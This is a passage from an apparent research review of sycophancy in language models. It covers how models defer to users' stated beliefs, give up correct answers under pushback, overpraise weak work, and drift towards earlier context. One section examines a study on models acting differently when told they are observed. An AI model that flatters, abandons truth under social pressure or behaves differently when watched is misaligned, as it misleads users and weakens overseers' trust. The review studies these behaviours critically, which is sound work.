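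The table shows how far each opinion moved the estimates, in log-odds. A shift of 0.1 raises a probability of 50% to about 52.5%, and a shift of 0.6 raises it to about 65%.

| Model | Shift for a third party's belief | Extra shift for the user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Phi-4 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |

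The extra shift for the user was statistically significant in all five models, but its size varied a lot. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift appeared even when someone other than the user held the belief, whereas Llama 3.2 3B moved towards the belief only when it was the user's. Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one person's opinion may imply that the user shares it. If so, the middle column already includes some deference to the user, and the last column understates the total deference.

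Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the models updated too far by the standard of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should reach after seeing new evidence. If a model puts the probability of an outcome at 40%, and is then given a fact that it rates as twice as likely if the outcome will happen as if it won't, its estimate should rise to 57%. They asked each model for its starting estimate and for how likely the new fact was in either case, calculated the correct result, and compared it with the model's updated estimate.

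Adding the user's belief usually increased the error when a model had already overshot (by 0.097 in GPT-4o mini, with probabilities measured from 0 to 1), and it reduced the error when the model had undershot (by 0.104 in GPT-4o mini). This is almost bound to happen, because a push in one direction makes an overshoot worse and an undershoot better. The calculation also doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so it cannot show how much weight that opinion deserved. The comparison between "I" and a stranger's name is more informative.

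### When the user cannot see the answer

People who flatter for approval have less reason to do so when the person they want to please won't know. Shapira and colleagues therefore told models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in another that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

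The user's false belief moved the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The researchers also checked that the models had understood the instructions by asking who would receive the answer, and by offering a choice between an option worth 0.8 points only if the user saw the response and one always worth 0.4. The models used the audience information when it affected which option was better.

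This is evidence against the idea that models work out, for each answer, whether they should please the user. It is weaker evidence against the approval account as a whole, partly because both conditions told the model that only correctness counted, so pleasing the user would not have helped in either. A condition in which the user's rating set the score would have tested the approval account better.

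Second, the models could answer only with the letter of an option, so they couldn't praise the user or soften a verdict. Third, training for approval might create a habit that persists without an audience. People who learned to nod in face-to-face conversation also nod on the telephone, where nobody can see them.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, report that observation changes what a model writes. They ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. They told some copies that researchers were monitoring the debate and some that nobody was. To others, they described an academic audience or an AI auditor. The main measure was how much vocabulary variety increased between the first and last rounds.

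The evidence is poor. Vocabulary variety rose by 24.9% when university researchers were watching and by 20.6% when nobody was, a difference that was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between debates that researchers monitored and those with an academic audience that did not monitor them. Debates with that audience also had longer messages, but only by about 3%.

The reported replication also matches the original results suspiciously closely. Individual debates varied so much that the averages of two independent sets of 20 should typically differ by one or two percentage points, yet three of the four pairs match to the first decimal place. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo describe their fifth condition inconsistently, as a private setting in one passage and as monitoring by an AI in another. Even if the results were sound, they could not show whether a model agrees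 more with a user when it is being watched, because the debates included no user with an opinion.

### Less sycophantic or more stubborn?

If the evidence account is right, a model that resists users may also resist good information. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding questions that a model had answered wrongly, in which the user or a credible source suggested the correct answer. These made up half of the total.

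Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic by the first measure, but it also did not adopt most suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools. Because the percentages combine helpful and harmful suggestions, they do not show how often each model was right to resist.

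Opus 5 may simply hold its answers more firmly than Sonnet 5. To rule out such differences between models, Shapira and colleagues also changed the behaviour of individual models, for instance by telling them to avoid being overly agreeable with the user. This reduced both their sycophancy and their deference to credible sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two smaller open-weight ones).

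The instructions mentioned only the user, but most of the expert opinions were also in the user's message. A model told to treat the user's claims as hypotheses might reasonably doubt the user's report of what a professor said. Even so, a developer who measures only how often a model gives in to users could, without noticing, make it worse at accepting corrections.

### Removing 1,000 weights

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism inside two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given in to a user. For every eligible weight, they estimated how much less likely those answers would become if the weight were zero. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

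The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer before and after this pruning. It includes results for forms of pressure that the researchers had not used to choose the weights.

| Pressure from the user | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a belief or a doubt | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Wishes for an answer | 57.7% | 38.7% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
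| Objects after the model has answered | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| Gives an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 72.1% | 45.5% |

Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The pruned models also did about as well as before on most general tests, including one that required learning new labels from examples in the prompt. However, they responded less to credible sources, even when the source was right. When a reliable source gave Llama the correct answer to a question it had got wrong, pruning reduced its shift towards that answer from 6.14 to 2.86 in log-odds.

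The researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave a higher overlap, 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so the choice of examples explains only part of the difference. But weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped by only about 1%, so the shared weights are not just those used to answer any factual question.

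Kumar and Chopra found more separation between agreement with sources and agreement with users. They identified one pattern of internal activity that distinguished prompts containing a source's claim from neutral prompts, and another that did the same for a user's claim, then removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points, but agreement with wrong users by only 16.8. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong users by 41.6 points and with wrong sources by 10.8. Two other models also showed a clear separation.

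The two findings can both be true. The studies used different models and methods, and a model could register users and sources separately but use some of the same weights to revise its answer. Separate patterns also do not prove that a model follows users for approval, since it could treat what users and sources say as evidence but process the two differently.

The wishes in the table are a bigger problem for the evidence account. "I'd be pleased if you said B" is no reason to think B is correct, yet such wishes changed Llama's answers about as often as stated beliefs did, and changed Qwen's much more often. Pruning weakened both effects, so the shared weights may help move a model towards whatever answer the prompt favours, with or without evidence for it.

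Another result suggests that Llama can distinguish a user's wishes from the user's claims. When the researchers asked it to consider whether the user was correct, wishes changed its answers only 4.3% of the time, while stated beliefs or doubts still changed them 21.8% of the time. The difference was smaller in Qwen.

Pruning also did not consistently reduce feedback or social sycophancy. The rate of overly positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. Llama's rate could be lowered, since a prompt against sycophancy reduced it to 25.3%. The case for a shared mechanism therefore covers only factual questions, and praise for a weak poem may well have a different cause.

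### Certainty, credentials and tone

If models treat a user's opinion as evidence, a more confident or better-qualified user should have more influence. In *Ask Don't Tell*, UK AISI took 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. Two AI models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

Answers to the questions scored near zero for sycophancy. Answers to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale, with statements lowest, then beliefs, then convictions. This partly fits the evidence account, because people who are sure are often more likely to be right. But "I believe" usually softens a claim, so under that account a belief should have had less influence than a plain statement. "I am convinced" also had more effect than "the user is convinced", although both give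 the model the same information about the same person.

Disagreeing with a first-person claim is more personal, which fits the approval account better. But the scoring included validation and alignment with the user's preferences, and a judge may find these more easily when the user has stated a preference. The topics also had no correct answers, so the results may not apply to factual questions.

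Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used factual questions and also found that "I believe" influenced models more than "they believe". When the user gave a randomly chosen wrong answer as their opinion, the seven small models tested agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4%. This would be surprising if the models were weighing evidence, because an expert's opinion should count for more.

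One reply, from *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), is that a model may discount a user's claim to be an expert because anyone can make it. The descriptions of expertise in that study also mostly indicated skill rather than a recognised position, such as board-certified physician. Expertise had a clearer effect in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), which tested how models responded when users challenged their answers to economics questions. This study separated a model's baseline tendency to give in from any further tendency that grows with the model's uncertainty. In GPT-5.4, a more expert user increased only the part that depends on uncertainty, as the evidence account would predict, but in Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, expertise increased only the baseline.

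Some influences on deference have little to do with either approval or evidence. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, varied a speaker's credentials separately from how sophisticated the speaker sounded, and found that some models deferred more to tone than to credentials. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end increased deference in all five models, by up to 9.9 percentage points.

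*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of stating false facts. Appeals to authority were more persuasive than average, while weakly worded claims and reports of what someone else believed were less so, which fits the view that models treat a user's claim as evidence. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and the tone an adult might use with a small child were also unusually persuasive. Neither is a reason to believe a claim, so if models are weighing evidence, they are using crude cues to do it.

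Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, propose another explanation, based on how people handle conversation. Accommodation means going along with what a speaker takes for granted, and epistemic vigilance means checking whether a claim and its source deserve trust. Someone who asks when the Eiffel Tower moved to Berlin has assumed that it did, and the easiest way to keep the conversation going is to supply a date. A model that does so may have accepted the assumption without questioning it, rather than sought the user's approval or judged the user to be well informed.

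### Where the tendency comes from

Du and colleagues also compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. For most kinds of claim, the base models accepted false statements in the prompt at least as often as the instruction-tuned versions, although the tuned Qwen3-8B accepted them 18.1% more than its base model. A model can therefore start following false claims without learning from people's approval. Text usually stays consistent with what came before it, so training a model to predict text already encourages it to go along with its context.

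This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. In the analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, preference training amplifies agreement that the model already sometimes produces. Text prediction could supply a general tendency to follow the context, and rewards for agreement could then give users' claims extra weight. The resulting model would follow a textbook more than a user and a user more than a stranger, even when the user could not see the answer.

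Researchers could test this by measuring how much more "I believe" sways a model's answers than "a friend believes" does, before and after preference training. If the difference appeared or grew only after that training, seeking approval would explain it. If it was just as large beforehand, the model had probably learned it from ordinary text, in which people often agree with the person they are talking to.

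## Is sycophancy a stable trait of a model, as self-monitoring is of a person?

People tend to talk about sycophancy as part of a model's character. They call some models flatterers and others blunt, much as psychologists call people high or low self-monitors.

### What a trait claim requires

To call sycophancy a trait, a researcher has to show that differences in sycophancy between models last, and that a model more sycophantic than others in one situation tends to be so in other situations too. The researcher also needs a measure that predicts the model's behavior outside the test.

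*PTCBENCH* (2026) notes that people's traits are fairly stable over time, even though people express them more in some situations than in others. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored people's posts on 26 psychological dimensions and found that only 26–28% of the variation came from stable differences between people, while the rest was between posts by the same person. One post is therefore a poor guide to its writer, but the average of 20 would have a reliability of about .88 on a scale from 0 to 1, because much of the variation between a person's posts cancels out.

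An equation makes the requirement for models more exact:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is how sycophantic model $j$ is in situation $i$ on attempt $k$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\tau_i$ is how much the situation brings out sycophancy in every model, $\beta_j$ is the model's general tendency, $\iota_{ij}$ is that model's particular reaction to that situation, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is chance. *Machine individuality* (2026) fitted this equation to models' ratings of words. For sycophancy to be a trait, $\beta_j$ has to vary a lot between models compared with how much $\iota_{ij}$ varies. Otherwise, knowing that a model overpraises users' poems would tell us little about whether it will correct a user who gets a date wrong.

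### How much models differ

Models clearly differ in how sycophantic they are. *Syco-bench*, a set of four tests, found substantial differences between models on each one. Models also differed widely on Cheng and colleagues' two-sided test of moral advice.

How long a difference in sycophancy between models lasts depends on what counts as the same model. A released version should behave much the same next month, but developers often replace the version behind a product's name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships.

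Sycophancy also varies widely with the situation. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to judge real conversations in which people had asked Claude for guidance, and reported sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sycophancy could still be a stable trait despite these differences. Even if every model flatters more when the subject is spirituality, the same model could be the most sycophantic on every subject. Testing this requires comparing several models across the same situations.

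### Do different kinds of sycophancy go together?

The four tests in *Syco-bench* measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, prefers an idea when the user claims it as their own, and plays along with delusional statements. *PARROT* (2025) reports that scores on the four tests were only weakly correlated across models, with correlations below 0.3. The benchmark's website suggests that the tests may capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy, or that some of them may not measure it well. Correlations across a small number of models are also imprecise. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.66.

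*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) found a more mixed pattern. After a model answered correctly, the researchers used one of several kinds of pressure to make it reconsider. Models that gave in to a rebuke from an expert also tended to give in to emotional appeals (correlation of 0.74). But those that gave in to mimicry, which the researchers link to surface imitation more than social influence, tended to resist appeals to authority (−0.51).

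Ye and colleagues point to a sharper disagreement. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval but the least on ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy. The comparison is rough because "Gemini" covers several models. SycEval also counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as sycophancy, and *PARROT* reports that such changes made up most of SycEval's total. A model could therefore score badly for accepting good corrections, which is also a problem in the comparison of Opus 5 with Sonnet 5.

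A test's format can also affect a model's score. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites evidence that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions shifts models' measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points. If sycophancy scores are as sensitive to format, two tests of the same tendency could give different results just because their question formats differ.

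### What researchers count as sycophancy

Part of the disagreement is about what "sycophancy" means. Ye and colleagues sorted 70 papers by what the model was flattering and whether it did so openly or subtly. The table shows how many papers covered each kind, and some covered more than one.

| What the model flatters | Openly | Subtly |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims and reasoning | 44 | 11 |
| Opinions and preferences | 30 | 16 |
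| The user's abilities and character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

Most of the evidence comes from tests of whether a model openly agrees with what a user claims. A model that does well on those tests could still flatter users in ways few researchers have looked for.

Ye and colleagues also asked their 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The experts gave the highest rating to abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back. They rated open and subtle agreement with a user's position about equally, at 1.13 and 1.20. Open flattery or validation of the user as a person averaged 1.15, but subtler forms, such as deferential language, averaged 0.14.

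The reliability of a single expert's ratings was .184, while that of the average across all 106 experts was .960. The second figure follows from the first and doesn't imply consensus, because averaging that many people produces a reliable ranking even if any two of them agree only slightly. The survey can't show whether the behaviours occur together in models, because a single tendency could underlie all of them whatever experts call it.

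### Agreement and praise inside a model

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate kinds of sycophancy in models' internal activity. They used simple questions that a model could reliably answer, such as 18 − 12. The user proposed a right or wrong answer, and the reply agreed or disagreed, with or without praise such as "You are brilliant". For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's activity over replies that showed it and subtracted the average over replies that did not:

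$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The result, $w$, is a direction in the model's activity. Adding a multiple of $w$ while the model writes should make the behaviour more common. If agreement and praise came from the same mechanism, strengthening one should strengthen the other.

It mostly did not. The table gives, in percentage points, the average change in the targeted behaviour and the largest change in any other measured behaviour.

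| Model | Target | Change in target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreement with false claims | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The researchers wrote the praise into the replies and had no realistic test of flattery. The effects were also much smaller on harder questions about common misconceptions. On these questions, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims 49.8% of the time, and steering the model along the agreement direction changed that rate only to 45.3% one way and 52.7% the other.

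Still, the finding fits the pruning experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which only factual sycophancy fell consistently. Fixing one kind of sycophancy may therefore leave the others in place.

However, separate mechanisms do not rule out a trait. Agreement and praise could still vary together across models, as arm length and leg length do across people. For example, a developer whose training rewards both could produce a model that does a lot of each and scores high on both tests.

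### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the tone of five models to see how training can produce such differences. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 replies from real conversations sound warmer without changing their content, then trained the models on the rewrites.

The warm models gave more wrong answers than the original models on four sets of factual questions. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine and averaged 7.43, although the paper's abstract gives the range as 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and shrank to 5.24 when users expressed admiration for the model.

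The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and 6.8 when the user stated neither a belief nor an emotion. More than half of the gap therefore appeared even when the user gave no opinion to agree with, and only about 4 of the 11 points seem to reflect a greater tendency to follow the user.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, so training on rewritten replies does not in itself make models much less accurate. But the researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, and such language is already close to social sycophancy. They also compared only 50 of the rewrites with the originals, so the rewrites may have lost some content.

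Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. The behaviour is similar, but the experiment is not evidence of a similar motive, because it measured only what the models wrote. In people, psychologists can measure the need for status or approval separately from how much a person adapts. A model could put warmth first without wanting anything from the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it may learn to do so from human conversations, where warmth and honesty often conflict.

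### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers usually measure self-monitoring with a questionnaire, which models can also fill in. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a standard test of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another of self-regulation, then compared the answers with the models' behaviour. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. They counted the model as sycophantic if it changed its answer.

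The questionnaires predicted behavior on the tasks poorly. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from human research, compared with 50% by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness they reported, but its effect on sycophancy was small and depended on the instruction's wording.

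This is weaker evidence against sycophancy being a trait than it seems. The results for each model came from comparing repeated runs of that model, and Han and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions makes most of their self-reports vary less between runs, which leaves little variation to predict behaviour from. Human studies compare different people, so the equivalent test is whether models that report more agreeableness are more sycophantic than other models. Twelve models are too few to answer that with much confidence.

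*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had small models play many characters and compared each character's agreeableness with its sycophancy. The correlation was 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B and 0.57 in Mistral 7B, but 0.01 in Qwen 3 0.6B and −0.29 in Yi 6B. Playing an agreeable character seems to make some models more sycophantic, but not others.

Questionnaires are also prone to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Han and colleagues cite studies in which models described themselves as unusually agreeable and free of neuroticism. An earlier example is less clear. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a self-esteem questionnaire that includes eight questions meant to catch people who present themselves too favourably. The model twice reached the threshold of three suspicious answers, but most of its results indicated very low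 self-esteem, which does not make a good impression.

A search of preprints found no study that gave a self-monitoring scale to a language model. The closest work was *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which collected more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, including statements from Lennox and Wolfe's self-monitoring scale. Researchers can use the answers to build "digital twins", models that imitate particular people. If a twin matched a person's self-monitoring score, that would show that it can predict their answers, but not that it adapts to audiences as they do.

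A model's answers to the self-monitoring scale would be hard to interpret. One statement describes having trouble changing one's behaviour to suit different people. Most chatbots can change their style on request, so a model could accurately mark this "false" whether or not it also changes its verdicts.

*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) avoided self-reports by comparing directions inside small models. In its preliminary results, the direction for sycophancy was most similar to the one for extraversion and had little or no relation to the one for openness. Wilmot equates acquisitive self-monitoring with a blend of extraversion and openness, so sycophancy matches the human trait only partly at best.

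### A model, a training recipe or a prompt?

The term "high self-monitor" probably describes a training recipe, if it describes anything here. Warmth training pushed five models of different sizes and designs in the same direction. After Anthropic added training data about personal guidance for Opus 4.7, sycophancy fell on relationships and on other subjects too. Successive versions of a model differ in many ways, so the new data may not explain the whole improvement. But such a broad improvement is some of the best evidence that sycophancy has a general component.

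Prompts can also have large effects, as the stored user profiles did in Jain and colleagues' study, but these effects are less dependable. Instructions to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than warmth training. *Measure what Matters* (2025) tested how models playing different personas would respond to various scenarios. The scenario explained about 39% of the variation in answers and the persona less than 4%, though the researchers consider the persona figure a lower bound.

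Calling a sycophantic model a "high self-monitor" is misleading. A model that praises every essay, whoever sends it, is sycophantic but doesn't adapt to its audience. Even in people, the label covers two almost unrelated kinds of adapting. It is more informative to say what a particular version of a model does under particular instructions, for example that Opus 4.7 with no added instructions gives up correct answers when users object.

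## Do a model's later answers move towards what it said earlier?

Suppose a user shows a model a business plan they are proud of, and the model calls it excellent. Twenty messages later, with that reply still in the context window, the user asks for a neutral score out of ten. The model might give a high score because the user kept pressing for approval. It might also do so because the window is full of praise, much of it the user's own, which could raise the score no matter who wrote the praise. Or the model might be following its earlier verdict because that verdict is labelled as its own.

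Only the last of these is an own-authorship effect, the part of carryover that occurs only when the earlier statement is presented as the model's own. It is the closest counterpart to the saying-is-believing effect in people, which seemed to depend on producing the message and not just on knowing the audience's view. Pressure from a user often works against carryover, because a model that gives in abandons what it said before.

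### Yielding to repeated pressure

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had one model try to talk another out of its position over ten rounds of conversation, using a single technique such as presenting information or appealing to empathy. The conversations covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries on which different models often disagree. Before and after each conversation, they asked the second model to choose between two opposing statements.

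When the persuader relied on information, GPT-5 switched sides in 72.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 27.2%. GPT-5's rate varied modestly with the persuader's technique and never fell below 60.8%. On a separate 0-to-100 agreement scale, GPT-5 moved by 29.4 points on average. If the answers that did not switch stayed where they were, those that switched moved by about 40 points on average, for example from 70 to 30.

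Some of this yielding may have been reasonable, since a good argument about a moral dilemma can justify a change of mind. A user who just repeats a claim offers no such argument and might have less effect.

Most of the change in stated opinions came in the early rounds. This may be because a model's first concession stays in the context window and makes the next one more likely, so that yielding to the persuader leads to carryover from the model's own earlier answers. But the persuader may also have used its best arguments first.

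Geng and colleagues also held debates in which both models argued for a side. If arguing for a position made a model less likely to abandon it, models should have switched less often in debates than when only the other model was trying to persuade. GPT-5 did switch less often, in 54.7% of debates. Claude switched in 24.9%, which was within its range for the persuasion techniques (15.1% to 29.3%), and DeepSeek V3.1 switched slightly more often in debates than under any of the techniques. The comparison is rough, because a model that is being persuaded writes replies too, but it gives little sign that arguing for a position makes a model harder to persuade.

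### Opinions and actions after reading

A model's answers can also shift when nobody is trying to persuade it. Geng and colleagues asked six models 51 survey questions, on subjects such as gun control, before and after the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, including *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*. In another version, the models did their own research on the web.

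Geng and colleagues measured behaviour as well as stated opinions. They gave the model a task and a set of tools, and a second model judged which position the first model's choices implied. Booking a vegan restaurant, for instance, implies some support for veganism. The table shows how often each measure changed. The researchers did not run the persuasion test on Gemini or Grok.

| Model | Opinion, after persuasion | Behaviour, after persuasion | Opinion, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
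|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 37.8% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 19.4% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Reading moved the models' opinions less than persuasion did, though the two tests used different questions. The shift generally grew as the models read more of the conservative texts, but with progressive texts it mostly appeared early or not at all. Web research changed stated opinions in only 1.7% to 10.8% of cases.

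Stated opinions and behaviour often didn't change together. If both were measured on the same cases, GPT-5 changed its stated opinion but not its behaviour in at least 29% of the persuasion tests, and Claude changed its behaviour but not its stated opinion in at least 10%. As the conversations got longer, behaviour also kept shifting after stated opinions had levelled off. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether it has really changed its position.

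Part of the change may be chance variation between attempts. After web research, GPT-5's stated opinions changed in only 1.7% of cases, so they seem fairly stable. Its behaviour changed in 9.9% of cases, and small shifts in behaviour could be mostly this kind of variation.

The books show that text can change a model's answers even when neither the model nor the user wrote it. Any test of whether a model is swayed by its own statements has to account for this.

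### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a version of the induced-compliance task. They ran the first study through the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with the memory feature switched off.

In 50 conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o that they were collecting essays about Vladimir Putin for a future experiment. They told it that it could freely choose whether to present him as a good or a bad leader, but that they already had some negative essays and needed more positive ones. In another 50, they said they needed negative essays. In the remaining 50, which served as a control group, GPT-4o wrote about a statistics topic, the normal distribution.

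The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated, and that it should ignore the previous one and give its true perceptions of Putin, based on its broad knowledge of the world. It rated his leadership, impact on Russia, economic policies and vision from 1 to 7. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that one rating could not influence the next.

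GPT-4o rated Putin 2.16 standard deviations higher after writing a positive essay about him than after writing the control essay, and 1.80 standard deviations lower after writing a negative one. The essays influenced its ratings even though it had been told to ignore them.

Lehr and colleagues recognised that this could be what they call a context window effect, in which 600 words of praise lead to a kinder rating without anything resembling a human attitude. They reasoned that such an effect should not depend on whether the model had chosen its essay. In a second study of 900 conversations, they therefore offered GPT-4o a choice in half of them. In the other half, they told it that it must write a positive (or negative) essay and added "I insist".

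The table shows the average ratings, standardised so that 0 is the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The effect sizes are the distances from the matching control group.

| Essay | Rating, ordered | Effect size, ordered | Rating, free choice | Effect size, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 2.75 |
| Control | −0.10 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Negative | −0.91 | 1.37 | −1.08 | 1.83 |

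The essays shifted the ratings both when GPT-4o was told what to write and when it nominally chose, but the shift was larger when it nominally chose. This difference was statistically significant for both kinds of essay. The shift was still about three-quarters as large when GPT-4o was told what to write, so most of the effect did not depend on choice.

GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice and then been swayed more by their arguments. To check, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on qualities such as clarity and how favourable they were. Taking these ratings into account barely changed the result.

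The effect of choice is also hard to explain as an attempt to please the requester. Someone who orders a positive essay seems to want it at least as much as someone who mentions being short of positive ones. If GPT-4o had been matching its ratings to what the requester seemed to want, orders should have shifted those ratings at least as much as requests that left it a choice.

The wording is harder to rule out, because the two requests differed in several phrases, any of which could have affected the ratings. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), the researchers confirmed the result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Putin, but changing the leader doesn't test whether it comes from having a choice or from the phrases used to offer one.

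Neither study included a group of conversations in which the model was asked for a positive essay but gave its ratings without writing it. Experiments with people have shown that such a group is important. Without it, some of the shift might have come from the request alone.

### How humanlike is the result?

Lehr and colleagues describe these effects as far larger than any in research on people, but the comparison is misleading. An effect size is the difference between groups divided by the variation within them. Repeated runs of one model vary much less than students, who are different people with different opinions, so the same movement on the scale produces a bigger effect size.

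Raw scores give a better idea than effect sizes of how GPT-4o's shift compares with people's. The Harvard Gazette reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one. That puts each set of ratings roughly 0.75 points from the control group, or about 12% of the seven-point scale. In the 2024 replication by Vaidis and colleagues, students who argued for an unpopular policy ended up about 6% of the scale away from the comparison group. The tasks were different, but on this measure GPT-4o moved about twice as far as the students, while the effect sizes suggest a ratio of about ten.

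The replication, the largest test in people, also found no detectable effect of choice, which makes GPT-4o's response to choice less humanlike than it seems. GPT-4o behaved more like the participants in the older published studies than like the students in the replication. The free-choice request used a standard instruction from those older studies, and GPT-4o's training text probably included many accounts of them, so it may have reproduced the pattern they describe. Nobody has shown this, but a test with unfamiliar instructions could check it.

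Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of the human self, arguing that an effect of choice implies an agent that chooses. They say their results do not suggest that it is conscious or feels discomfort. But even the claim about a self goes further than the evidence, because a model could respond differently to the words "freely choose" and "I insist" without representing itself as the one who chose.

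### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that a model's output depends on all the text in its context window, whoever wrote it. They argue that any prompt affects a model through the context window, so the context window is not a rival explanation of the result. Small changes in a prompt's format or wording can change a model's answers dramatically, and they see no evidence that the effect of choice is a different kind of effect.

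Three repeats of the first Putin study added conversations in which the user, rather than GPT-4o, supplied the essay. The first repeat used the chat website, the second used the API (the interface for programmers), and the third pasted the whole exchange into a single text that labelled the essay as the model's or the user's. The essay's tone affected the ratings in every version, including when the model had not written the essay.

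This is good evidence that an essay can sway a model that didn't write it. Authorship could still matter, because Cummins and colleagues report no test in their letter of whether the ratings moved further when the essay was the model's own. They also left out the comparison between choice and orders, which was the main evidence for an effect beyond that of the context window.

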